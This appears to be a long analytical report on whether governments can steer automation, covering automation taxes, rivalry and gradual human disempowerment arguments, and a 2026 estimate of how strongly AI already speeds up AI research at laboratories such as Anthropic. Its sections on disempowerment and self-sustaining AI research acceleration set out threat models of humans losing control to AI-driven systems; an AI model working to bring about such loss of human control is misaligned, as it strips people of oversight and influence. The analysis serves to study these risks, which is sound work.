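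An automation tax has a similar counting problem. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax authorities could use payroll records, mandatory reports and audits of what firms buy. That could work for a company that replaces 500 support staff with software, but it would be much harder for a new company that never hired any, because there would be no earlier workforce for comparison. A tax that fell only on firms with a history of employing people would favor their newest competitors.

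One reply is that the tax doesn't need to be exact. In the five-firm example, half the ideal tax would reduce automation to 49% and recover three-quarters of the lost profit, assuming firms got the revenue back. But twice the ideal tax would reduce automation to 7% and leave firms no better off than with no tax. Officials who are unsure of the right rate should therefore start low.

Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest that governments commit in advance to taxes or subsidies that take effect once an innovation's impact is clear. Inventors, rather than officials, would then have to predict that impact, and they may be better at it. They would also have to trust a later government to honour the promise, which could be difficult when the payment is ten years away.

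Cutting payroll taxes avoids the problem because it requires no judgement about technology. But it is less precise, since it makes labour cheaper in every job, including those not at risk of automation.

### If taxed firms move abroad

If only one country taxes automation, it may lose the work. If moving a task abroad costs 0.1 and the tax at home is 0.28, firms will move it. Workers lose their jobs anyway, and the government collects nothing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their model covers a closed industry and that a tax in one country could push adoption offshore. They see this as a reason for countries to coordinate, or to charge imports at the border, as some do with carbon.

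A border charge would make a foreign firm pay as if it had automated at home. The charge seems considerably harder to calculate for automation than for carbon, because officials would need to know how many tasks people would otherwise have done, rather than how much fuel a factory burned. They would need to know this about a company they could not audit, perhaps for a service that arrives over the internet.

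The threat of relocation is weaker where the work has to happen near the customer. A hospital cannot move its wards abroad, and a supermarket needs people or machines in the shop to stack its shelves. A government could begin with such industries, although the office work that AI is best suited to is often the easiest to move. Lower payroll taxes carry less risk because they make employing people within the country more attractive.

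Trade also affects how large the tax should be. If a country exports nearly everything an industry makes, the industry's workers buy little of the output, so laying them off barely reduces its sales. The layoff trap then gives the country hardly any reason to tax the industry, though concern for the workers' incomes might still justify a tax.

### If lost growth costs workers more

Workers also gain from automation through cheaper goods and, in many cases, higher wages. Jones and Tonetti attribute most US productivity growth since 1950 to newly automated tasks, though their estimate is shaky. A policy that protects wages today could leave workers poorer later.

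Whether slowing automation helps workers in the long run depends on how much it slows growth. In Korinek and Stiglitz's task model, cutting automation from 40% to 30% raised wages by 14% and caused a one-time output loss of about 2%. If the cut also reduced yearly growth from 2% to 1.5%, workers would be worse off after about 27 years. If growth fell only to 1.9%, that would take about 135 years. Advocates of steering therefore need to show that their policies have very little effect on growth, which they cannot do with the simple models above because those models do not include growth.

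A tax on each automated task would first discourage so-so automation, which saves firms little, while allowing automation that saves more. In the five-firm example, the tax reduces the number of automated tasks by 44% but the cost savings by only 24%, because the last tasks to be automated save little once firms have paid to fit the machines into their work.

Even so, giving up a quarter of the savings is a real cost, and firms might respond by investing less in better machines. Advocates can answer that steering moves research to other uses and need not reduce the total. A grant for tools that help nurses could produce as much progress as one for tools that replace them. This is plausible where both kinds of research are promising, but if a government insisted on the less promising kind, it would raise wages but slow growth.

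## The view that competition and declining reliance on workers defeat control

Taxes, grants and rules can redirect automation only if governments are able and willing to impose them. Two arguments cast doubt on this. One is that any company or country that holds back will lose to rivals that don't. The other is that institutions look after people largely because they need their work, so they will do less for people as machines take over that work. Both imply that institutions will stop steering automation on people's behalf. Some supporters of these arguments are trying to bring about full automation sooner, while others hope to prevent the outcome they predict.

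### Why rivalry might decide

Mechanize, a company that says it aims to automate the whole economy, makes the first argument most bluntly. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where any barriers people put up only delay the water. On this view, roughly the same technologies will arrive in roughly the same order whatever anyone prefers, and one of them is AI that fully replaces workers.

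Their main evidence is that inventors often have the same idea at the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that industry still uses to make aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain separately built jet engines in the late 1930s. Societies with no contact also developed similar inventions. The Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and professional armies, much like the Spanish, when Hernán Cortés reached them in 1519. AI seems to fit the pattern too. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

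These cases show that individual inventors are replaceable, but they are weaker evidence about rules that bind everyone at once. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 30% chance of making the same invention in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%, and it is still 96% if one company drops out. A rule that cut every company's chance to 3% would lower the total to 26%, but over ten years the chance that at least one succeeds would reach 95%. In this example, one company's restraint hardly matters and a shared rule would delay the invention by a few years, but Barnett and colleagues could still be right about the long run.

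Barnett and colleagues also describe governments that tried to restrict a technology and failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing presses, but Protestantism kept growing. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread online. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have held back nuclear power, but point out that coal and gas can substitute for it. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries have developed them, although most have not.

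The printing, machinery and encryption cases all involve restrictions that people got around. None involves a country that rejected a technology and fell behind, which is what Barnett and colleagues predict for any nation that rejects AI. How far it would fall behind depends on how much faster its rivals grow. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, and one holds back and grows 2% a year. If its rival grows 10% a year, the rival's economy is twice as large after ten years and four and a half times as large after twenty. If the rival grows 2.5% a year, its economy is only 10% larger after twenty years.

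If hard-to-automate tasks keep growth slow, a government that restrains automation would face a smaller gap with its rivals, which it could tolerate for a long time. The argument from rivalry between states is then much weaker. Weapons may be an exception, because a country could gain a military lead without faster growth in the rest of its economy.

Barnett and colleagues also doubt that AI designed to assist workers could compete with AI that replaces them. In their example, someone has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. If a cleaner earns $20 an hour and can clean four rooms an hour with good tools, each room costs at least $5, even if the tools are free. A robot that cleans a room for $4 would be cheaper. To keep the work, the cleaner would need tools that allowed more than five rooms an hour, or would have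 to accept less than $16 an hour.

### Capital as a process that speeds itself up

The British philosopher Nick Land holds a more extreme version of this view, in which capital is a self-accelerating process and people are little more than its temporary means. His 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* predicts that anyone who tries to deal with the process coherently will be too slow. He argues that people assume they will have time to deliberate because they used to have it, but that this time can shrink. In a passage reproduced in Patheos' *Christianity and Christchurch* (2019), he says the rush leads to "terminal institutional paralysis" and imagines accelerationism laughing at people who finally decide to act.

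Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, two left-wing theorists, had already answered Land's earlier work in a 2013 manifesto. They shared his enthusiasm for technology but not his belief that politics was finished. They thought he confused speed with direction. Capitalism moves quickly, they argued, but within limits that markets set, and a political movement could take over its technology and use planning to serve common ends. Their later book *Inventing the Future* called for full automation so that people would not have to work for a living.

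Land offers a vision more than a testable theory, and he doesn't explain why every institution must be slower than the process it tries to govern. In his early book *The Thirst for Annihilation*, he wrote that political intervention had always been part of capitalist economies and had restrained the worst of competition. That passage, quoted in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, supports Williams and Srnicek better than it supports his later view.

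### What rivalry leaves open

*Technocalvinism* (2025) is a point-by-point reply to Mechanize by Luke Drago, who co-founded a start-up that builds AI for individual users. Drago notes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, and that the Incas loaded cargo onto llamas but never hitched them to carts. Societies can evidently leave a useful invention unused. Drago anticipates the response that wheels arrived eventually, and objects that a prediction with no date can never be proved wrong.

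He makes the same complaint about the claim that nobody can stop a technology with "overwhelming" advantages. Barnett and colleagues discount human cloning, for example, because its benefits would take decades to appear. That may be correct, but applying the rule requires a way to tell which advantages are overwhelming before knowing whether the technology was stopped.

Drago's best example is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported it for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, and costs fell as production grew. Barnett and colleagues already accept that people can give up a technology when a good substitute exists, and this example suggests that governments can help create one.

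Drago hopes AI that assists workers could become such a substitute for full automation. He expects it to have more customers, which would give its makers more chances to improve it, and he thinks people would pay a great deal to stay employable. But this market would have to develop before too many of those customers lost their incomes. Even then, cheaper tools would not change the wage in the cleaning example. Assistance has better prospects where workers contribute local knowledge or judgement that a general-purpose system lacks.

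He also argues that AI arrived early because of choices people made. Google published the design behind modern language models when keeping it secret might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by wealthy donors. This is good evidence that timing isn't fixed. But slowing a technology is harder than speeding it up, because it usually takes nearly every organisation rather than just one.

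How an economy reaches full automation can matter even if full automation is inevitable. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technological determinist, compares how British colonies became independent. Britain was going to lose its empire anyway, according to the post, but Canada and Australia took power gradually and peacefully, while millions of people in India lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. An economy could likewise reach full automation with or without safety nets, and with one company in charge or many.

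Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology they can't prevent. This is a large concession, because a government that can do either still has some control. *Human agency at stake* takes a similar middle position, arguing that automation is inevitable but that its inevitability is not what curtails human agency.

In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objects that Mechanize ignores the possibility of humanity becoming better at acting together. He is also one of the best-known proponents of the second argument, so he fears that people will lose control, but he does not think this is inevitable.

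### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe two kinds of pressure that keep institutions working for people. Explicit pressure includes voting and boycotting companies. Implicit pressure exists because institutions can't function without people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and it needs most citizens to obey most laws without being forced to. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit pressure may matter more than elections.

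In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) explain the same idea through incentives. Governments build schools partly because educated people produce more and pay more tax. Technology companies offer engineers free meals and laundry because engineers can leave. If AI does the work, neither expense brings much return. Drago and Laine accept that parents may always want human teachers, but ask who will pay for the schools once education no longer makes people more productive.

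As historical support, Drago and Laine cite a study by MacInnes and colleagues (2024) of how technology changes the kinds of state that survive competition. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, so armies grew, power spread, and economic inequality fell. Drago and Laine worry that AI could reverse this by letting a state fight and produce without most of its people.

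The example makes it plausible that rulers treat people better when they need them. But much else changed between the Bronze and Iron Ages, and soldiers can turn on a ruler, which gives them a kind of leverage that accountants don't have. The example also assumes that less competitive states don't last. *Water Above the Ocean* points out that the Amish still live by their own rules despite economic pressure to change, although they live in a country that defends them.

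### From replaced workers to faster replacement

The political loop begins when companies replace workers. Drago and Laine expect large office-based firms to stop hiring junior staff before they dismiss anyone. If a firm with 1,000 employees loses a tenth of its staff each year and replaces none of them, it has 590 left after five years without laying anyone off, so laws that protect workers against mass dismissals would not apply. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop training for work they expect to lose, and firms stop training them, so human skills decline before machines take over.

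This view depends on an assumption about how far AI will replace workers. Drago and Laine describe AI replacing workers from the most junior jobs upward until a few companies need no staff, not even a chief executive, but they call the last stage speculative. They also list obstacles, including regulation, unions, high costs and senior jobs that depend on prestige or personal skills.

Replacing workers with machines weakens their bargaining power, though not necessarily in proportion to the number of jobs lost. Suppose a port employs 1,000 dockers and machines replace 950 of them. If nobody else can do the remaining work, the last 50 can still shut the port by striking, and they may demand higher pay. But they bargain only for themselves, and every pay rise they win gives the port more reason to replace them too.

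Governments also depend on people when they use force. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and a ruler who mistreats the population risks losing the loyalty of security forces recruited from it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both checks. A regime that needed a few hundred technicians would still depend on some people, but keeping them happy would cost far less than keeping an army happy.

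The next step in the argument is that machine owners can spend their gains on influencing governments and public opinion, as Kulveit and colleagues point out the tobacco industry did for decades. Companies clearly lobby and sometimes win, but it is much less clear that the owners of AI would act as one group, since a shop whose customers are losing their wages wants different policies than a chip maker does. Voters would also still outnumber these owners.

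In another post, which Drago quotes, Mechanize makes the related point that if the rich could get whatever they wanted, they would have abolished progressive taxes and large welfare programmes long ago. Drago answers that this argument relies on states that still have strong incentives to care about ordinary people. He is right that this limits the evidence. Today's welfare states show that voters can prevail over the rich where most voters' work is valuable, but nobody knows whether that would continue if their work lost its value.

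Kulveit and colleagues forecast that elections will continue but voters will have less influence over what the government does. Politicians might depend on AI to draft laws and explain what existing laws mean, while the police might use it to stop protests before they start. But better AI could also help voters and journalists follow what a government is doing.

A government under the influence of machine owners might subsidise data centres, weaken employment rights, or keep taxing payrolls but not machines. Any of these would lead firms to automate more tasks, starting the cycle again. Rivalry between countries also encourages automation. Drago and Laine think a state that taxed AI to pay for a basic income could fall behind others that didn't.

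Even if every step happens, the loop may stop well before workers lose everything. Suppose new machines reduce the labour share by 5 percentage points, and each point lost then leads to a further change through politics:

| Political effect of each point lost | Total fall in the labour share |
|---|---|
| Workers regain 0.4 points, because voters demand protection | 3.6 points |
| Workers lose another 0.5 points | 10 points |
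| Workers lose another 0.8 points | 25 points |
| Workers lose another point or more | No limit until the share reaches zero |

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect one of the lower rows of the table, but they don't estimate how strong the effect is. Even its direction is uncertain, because widespread job losses could produce a backlash. They suggest measures such as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. These could help show which row a country is in, though probably only after several rounds.

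### Richer but less powerful

People could lose influence over the economy while becoming better off. Suppose an economy produces $100 and people control how $60 of it is spent. If output grows to $1,200 and people control $120, they have twice as much to spend, but their share has fallen from 60% to 10%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and warn that rapid growth could hide it. They use the term absolute disempowerment for when people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

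In an early 2025 article, Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He and his colleagues at Mechanize still expect most people to prosper, because government support, investments or charity could replace wages. Their optimism therefore depends on institutions that can and will distribute the gains from automation, which the second argument calls into question.

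Even if redistribution prevented poverty, it could also give officials more power over the people it supported, a drawback that the economics of taxes and transfers leaves out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. They call this shifting the burden, because the problem moves from the economy to the state.

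Giving people shares in AI companies could reduce that dependence, because a government might find shares harder to take away than a monthly payment. Shares could also keep people comfortable, but they don't guarantee influence when the economy is changing fast. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution rich and powerful and still lost out to entrepreneurs.

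### Other reasons for governments to care

The need for labour is only one reason governments treat people well. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, each had a single autocratic ruler for decades, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

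Neither government needed much tax from its people, so something else must explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend more on the public when they fear a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that this protection wouldn't survive advanced AI, because a state with good enough surveillance and drones would have little to fear from a revolt. Their reply is plausible, but it requires an assumption about weapons and policing in addition to the original one about work. Established democratic institutions can also protect people, as in Norway, and Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary to escape the problem.

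Retired people are also a partial counterexample. Few of them work, yet rich countries spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote. But the money comes largely from people who work and expect to retire themselves. A country where hardly anyone worked would still have voters, but it would need to tax machines or their owners instead of workers.

The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving without interruption while the society around it weakens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in several accounts of gradual disempowerment. But chip factories and data centres need investors, stable supplies and a good deal of public order. If mass unemployment caused a political crisis, AI development might stall before machines could manage without people. That would interrupt the sequence of events the argument predicts, though it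 wouldn't necessarily give people back their influence.

### What supporters want to do

Drago and Laine consider three ways in which AI might remove the danger. It could create so much wealth that nobody has to compete, but they note that people have remained greedy and competitive through every previous increase in wealth. It could let a single government or company end competition by taking over, but then nobody could correct that ruler's mistakes. Or it could help people coordinate on a scale impossible today. They take this last possibility seriously, but expect AI to replace workers before it improves institutions. That order is a guess, and governments could influence it by funding the use of AI to improve institutions.

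They want better defences against AI disasters, so that governments have less reason to concentrate control. They also want stronger democratic institutions and AI that ordinary people can own and direct. Drago's company sells this kind of AI, so he has a commercial interest in their forecast, as Mechanize has in its own. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also puts much of the work outside the AI systems, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their needs. No single machine causes this kind of loss of control, so making each machine obey its owner wouldn't prevent it.

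Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic about remedies. They support taxes on AI revenue and requirements for human oversight, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs, the more companies gain by avoiding it. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, though they believe people can still intervene. Barnett and colleagues favor speed because they expect full automation to bring medical cures and great wealth, which delay would postpone. But if the second argument is even partly right, workers have more bargaining power now than they will later, so guarantees about how the gains are shared will be easier to win before full automation.

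## How strong the feedback is in 2026

How much time people have to win such guarantees depends partly on how much AI already speeds up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues made a first attempt to measure this feedback in September 2026, and estimated that it was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but was getting stronger. Two months later, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both results can be right, because feedback that is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself can still double the pace of progress.

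### Three links in the loop

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, progress accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, and the product is above one exactly when feedback strength is.

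The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. An algorithm is twice as efficient if it reaches the same capability with half the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples every year. Research effort combines staff with the computing power they use for experiments, and both have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1. At that return, a company has to double its research effort each time efficiency doubles, or progress slows.

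They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They put the response of capability to algorithms at about 6.5, so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index and a doubling adds about 4.5. They infer this from how scores rise with the computing power used in training, assuming that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling computing power.

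That leaves the response of research effort to capability, for which they have almost no direct evidence. They therefore work out how large it would need to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15.

For efficiency to keep doubling at the same pace, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. One doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that rate would roughly double research effort, just enough to produce the next doubling at the same pace. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

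### From a fourfold speed-up to 9% a point

To see whether AI meets this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, its programming tool. At that time, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. Anthropic's researchers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is

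ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09,

or 9% a point. The product of the three terms is then 0.56, well below one. The same arithmetic gives a result for any other speed-up:

| Speed-up over 16 points | Rise in research effort per point | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12 times | 16% | 1.01 |

The numbers match only loosely because staff gave the fourfold figure for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8.

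A bigger weakness is the estimate of the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5 times a year, for small training runs, to 10 times a year. At 10 times a year, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% a point, so a response of 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The estimate of the return could also be too high. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year for the same rate of progress, the return is below 1 and the threshold is higher. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's contributors, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

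### Why fourfold is probably too high

The fourfold figure is people's own estimate of their output. According to gentic.news, it was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. Such estimates depend heavily on the question asked. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Someone who uses AI to produce five charts in the time one used to take has not done five times as much useful research if one chart would have been enough.

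Experiments show even smaller gains. In early 2025, METR timed experienced open-source developers with and without AI and found that they took 19% longer with it. In a February 2026 update, METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits, though both estimates are consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher, because the experiment lost some of the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI. But it also found that developers' own estimates of the speed-up can be quite unreliable.

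METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of such evidence in a May 2026 review of one of the company's risk reports. It objected to the small sample, coarse questions and question framing in a staff survey, and concluded that the results provided little information about the level of risk.

Even if researchers really did become four times as productive, research effort would rise less than fourfold, because experiments also need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one third, the fourfold gain multiplies research effort by only about 1.6 (the cube root of 4), which works out to 3% a point. The calibration leaves out this correction, so its figure of 9% a point is closer to an upper limit than a best guess.

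Some evidence for a large effect doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies each researcher gets more than twice as much done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That condition is hard to meet when AI writes most of the code, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

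### An average can hide a rise

The 9% is an average over more than a year, but acceleration depends on the effect of the next point. If the first eight of the 16 points had added nothing to research effort and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the response over those last eight would have been ln(4)/8, or about 17% a point. That is above the threshold, even though the average is far below it.

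Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably rising. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since the early models could do almost nothing useful in a laboratory. Anthropic compared the next step its models chose in a research session with the step a person chose. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news.

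More recent self-reports point the same way. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that staff told METR that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort did double between those two models, the response would pass the threshold unless the newer model scores at least 4.5 points higher. All the doubts about the fourfold figure apply here too. But if people exaggerate by a similar factor each time, the exaggeration cancels out when the two reports are compared, so the relative increase may be more informative than either number.

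### What the laboratories measure

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90%. It did not reach AL5 in any area.

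Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used AI to help rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that this is risky and that there is no standard method. A more basic limitation is that the index measures who does the work, while the feedback condition depends on how much more work gets done. If the 26% were a share of working time and those tasks took no time, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74%. Claude also speeds up much of that remaining work, but the index doesn't show by how much.

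Between August and October 2026, METR researchers assessed how fast models were improving by looking at training data, staffing, test results for unreleased models and staff surveys. They also interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration.

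The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods of analysing the tests, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast by comparison. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI tends to improve most.

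Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help rivals go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and he promised a separate analysis by Anthropic.

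The company's earlier reports, published with recent Claude models, gave slightly lower estimates of the speed-up, first at least 1.5 times and then about 1.7, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### How a weak loop can double the pace

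A doubling does not by itself show that feedback strength is above one. Suppose the product of the three terms is 0.56, and that staff and computing power for experiments keep growing as they did before AI helped with research. Each 1% gain in efficiency then leads to a further 0.56%, which leads to another 0.31%, and so on. The gains add up to

1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3.

Algorithmic progress would eventually settle at about 2.3 times its old pace. If the product were above one, the sum would have no limit and the pace would keep rising.

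The comparison with METR's 1.9 is rough. Progress on the index also comes from training compute, whose growth did not speed up, so algorithms and data must have improved at more than twice their earlier rate. Still, the result fits the calibration of Cunningham and colleagues reasonably well, though it would also fit the early stage of a stronger loop. If the pace levels off while staff and computing power keep growing steadily, the loop is probably below the threshold. If the pace doubles again without faster growth in those inputs, the case for self-sustaining acceleration becomes much stronger.

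Acceleration can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, but linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method can speed up progress whether or not AI helped invent it. Lorica notes METR's estimate that factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now.

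### Narrow gains and bottlenecks

Faster progress on an index need not spread to everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI improve algorithms, from broad capability, which makes it useful across the economy. The feedback loop can continue with narrow capability alone. AI could become very good at making training cheaper, because a computer can check the result in minutes, while hardly improving at managing a building site.

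The condition for broad capability to accelerate as well has an extra term for how the benefit of better algorithms changes as they improve. Suppose feedback strength in algorithms is 1.2, but each 1% gain in efficiency makes further gains 0.3% less useful for broad capability. The total is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so growth in broad capability would slow down even as progress in algorithms accelerated.

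The narrow loop can weaken too, partly because some improvements have a ceiling. If the software that runs calculations on chips uses half their capacity, perfecting it can only double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The result for the agents comes from a single run, and newer models may do better.

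Computing power could be a tighter limit. By one estimate, 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training outside the final runs of its released models. If better ideas always need bigger experiments, additional AI researchers would mostly wait for chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power, but the evidence was inconclusive.

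There is also evidence that many algorithmic advances help only large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either training compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more training compute. They note that researchers may have developed such algorithms because they expected computing power to keep growing. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might find algorithms that need less of it. Political opposition could slow that growth. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

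Data may be a bottleneck if much of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Companies can't keep repeating the gain from filtering out poor text. AI might help write new training exercises for models, but that is easiest where it can also check the answers.

Human judgement also remains a constraint. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. As Claude writes more code, people have more to review, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* says human review has become the constraint inside Anthropic. This may help explain why the amount of code rose eightfold while the models improved only about twice as fast.

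METR nevertheless found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year. This finding is the most important challenge to the view that the feedback loop will soon fade, because METR had access to internal data that outside economists lack. But thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see which ones METR considered or how close they were.

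### Little effect so far in other firms

The calibration leaves out the loop in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data, because Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower. The research loop contributes 0.56, so financial loops would have to add another 0.44 to reach the threshold of 1. How much they add depends partly on whether AI makes the rest of the economy more productive.

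Nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years, according to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Around 70% of the firms use AI, but executives use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter don't use it at all. On average, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. They also expected it to cut employment by 0.7%, while their employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

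A separate survey of American executives, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), also found little sign that AI would reduce total employment in the near term. It reports that large companies expect to cut jobs because of AI while smaller ones expect modest growth, and that routine clerical work is already declining.

Measured results lead to much the same conclusion as opinions. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares large American companies between 2016 and 2025 and finds that deeper adopters of AI do not consistently earn more revenue per employee. This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, since companies with less productive staff may be more eager to adopt it. Revenue per employee is also a crude measure of productivity, because a firm that used AI to cut its prices could become more productive without earning more.

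These findings fit the slow growth that weak-link models predict for the whole economy. They are much weaker evidence about AI laboratories, whose staff use the technology far more and whose work suits it better. They also don't rule out a strong feedback loop through money, because an AI company can buy chips with investors' money long before its customers become more productive. Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories rely largely on outside investment and that revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year.

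### Data that would settle the matter

The most useful missing measurement is how much one more point of capability adds to research output. A company could estimate this by randomly assigning research teams either its newest model or the previous one and comparing their progress. If the models were two points apart, a gain of more than about 30% in research output would suggest that the loop had crossed the threshold. Measuring only coding productivity would not be enough, since coding is only one part of research.

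Companies could also help estimate the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the computing power used to train models since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving. They also ask how companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and how fast each is growing. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether faster progress comes from stronger feedback or a bigger budget.

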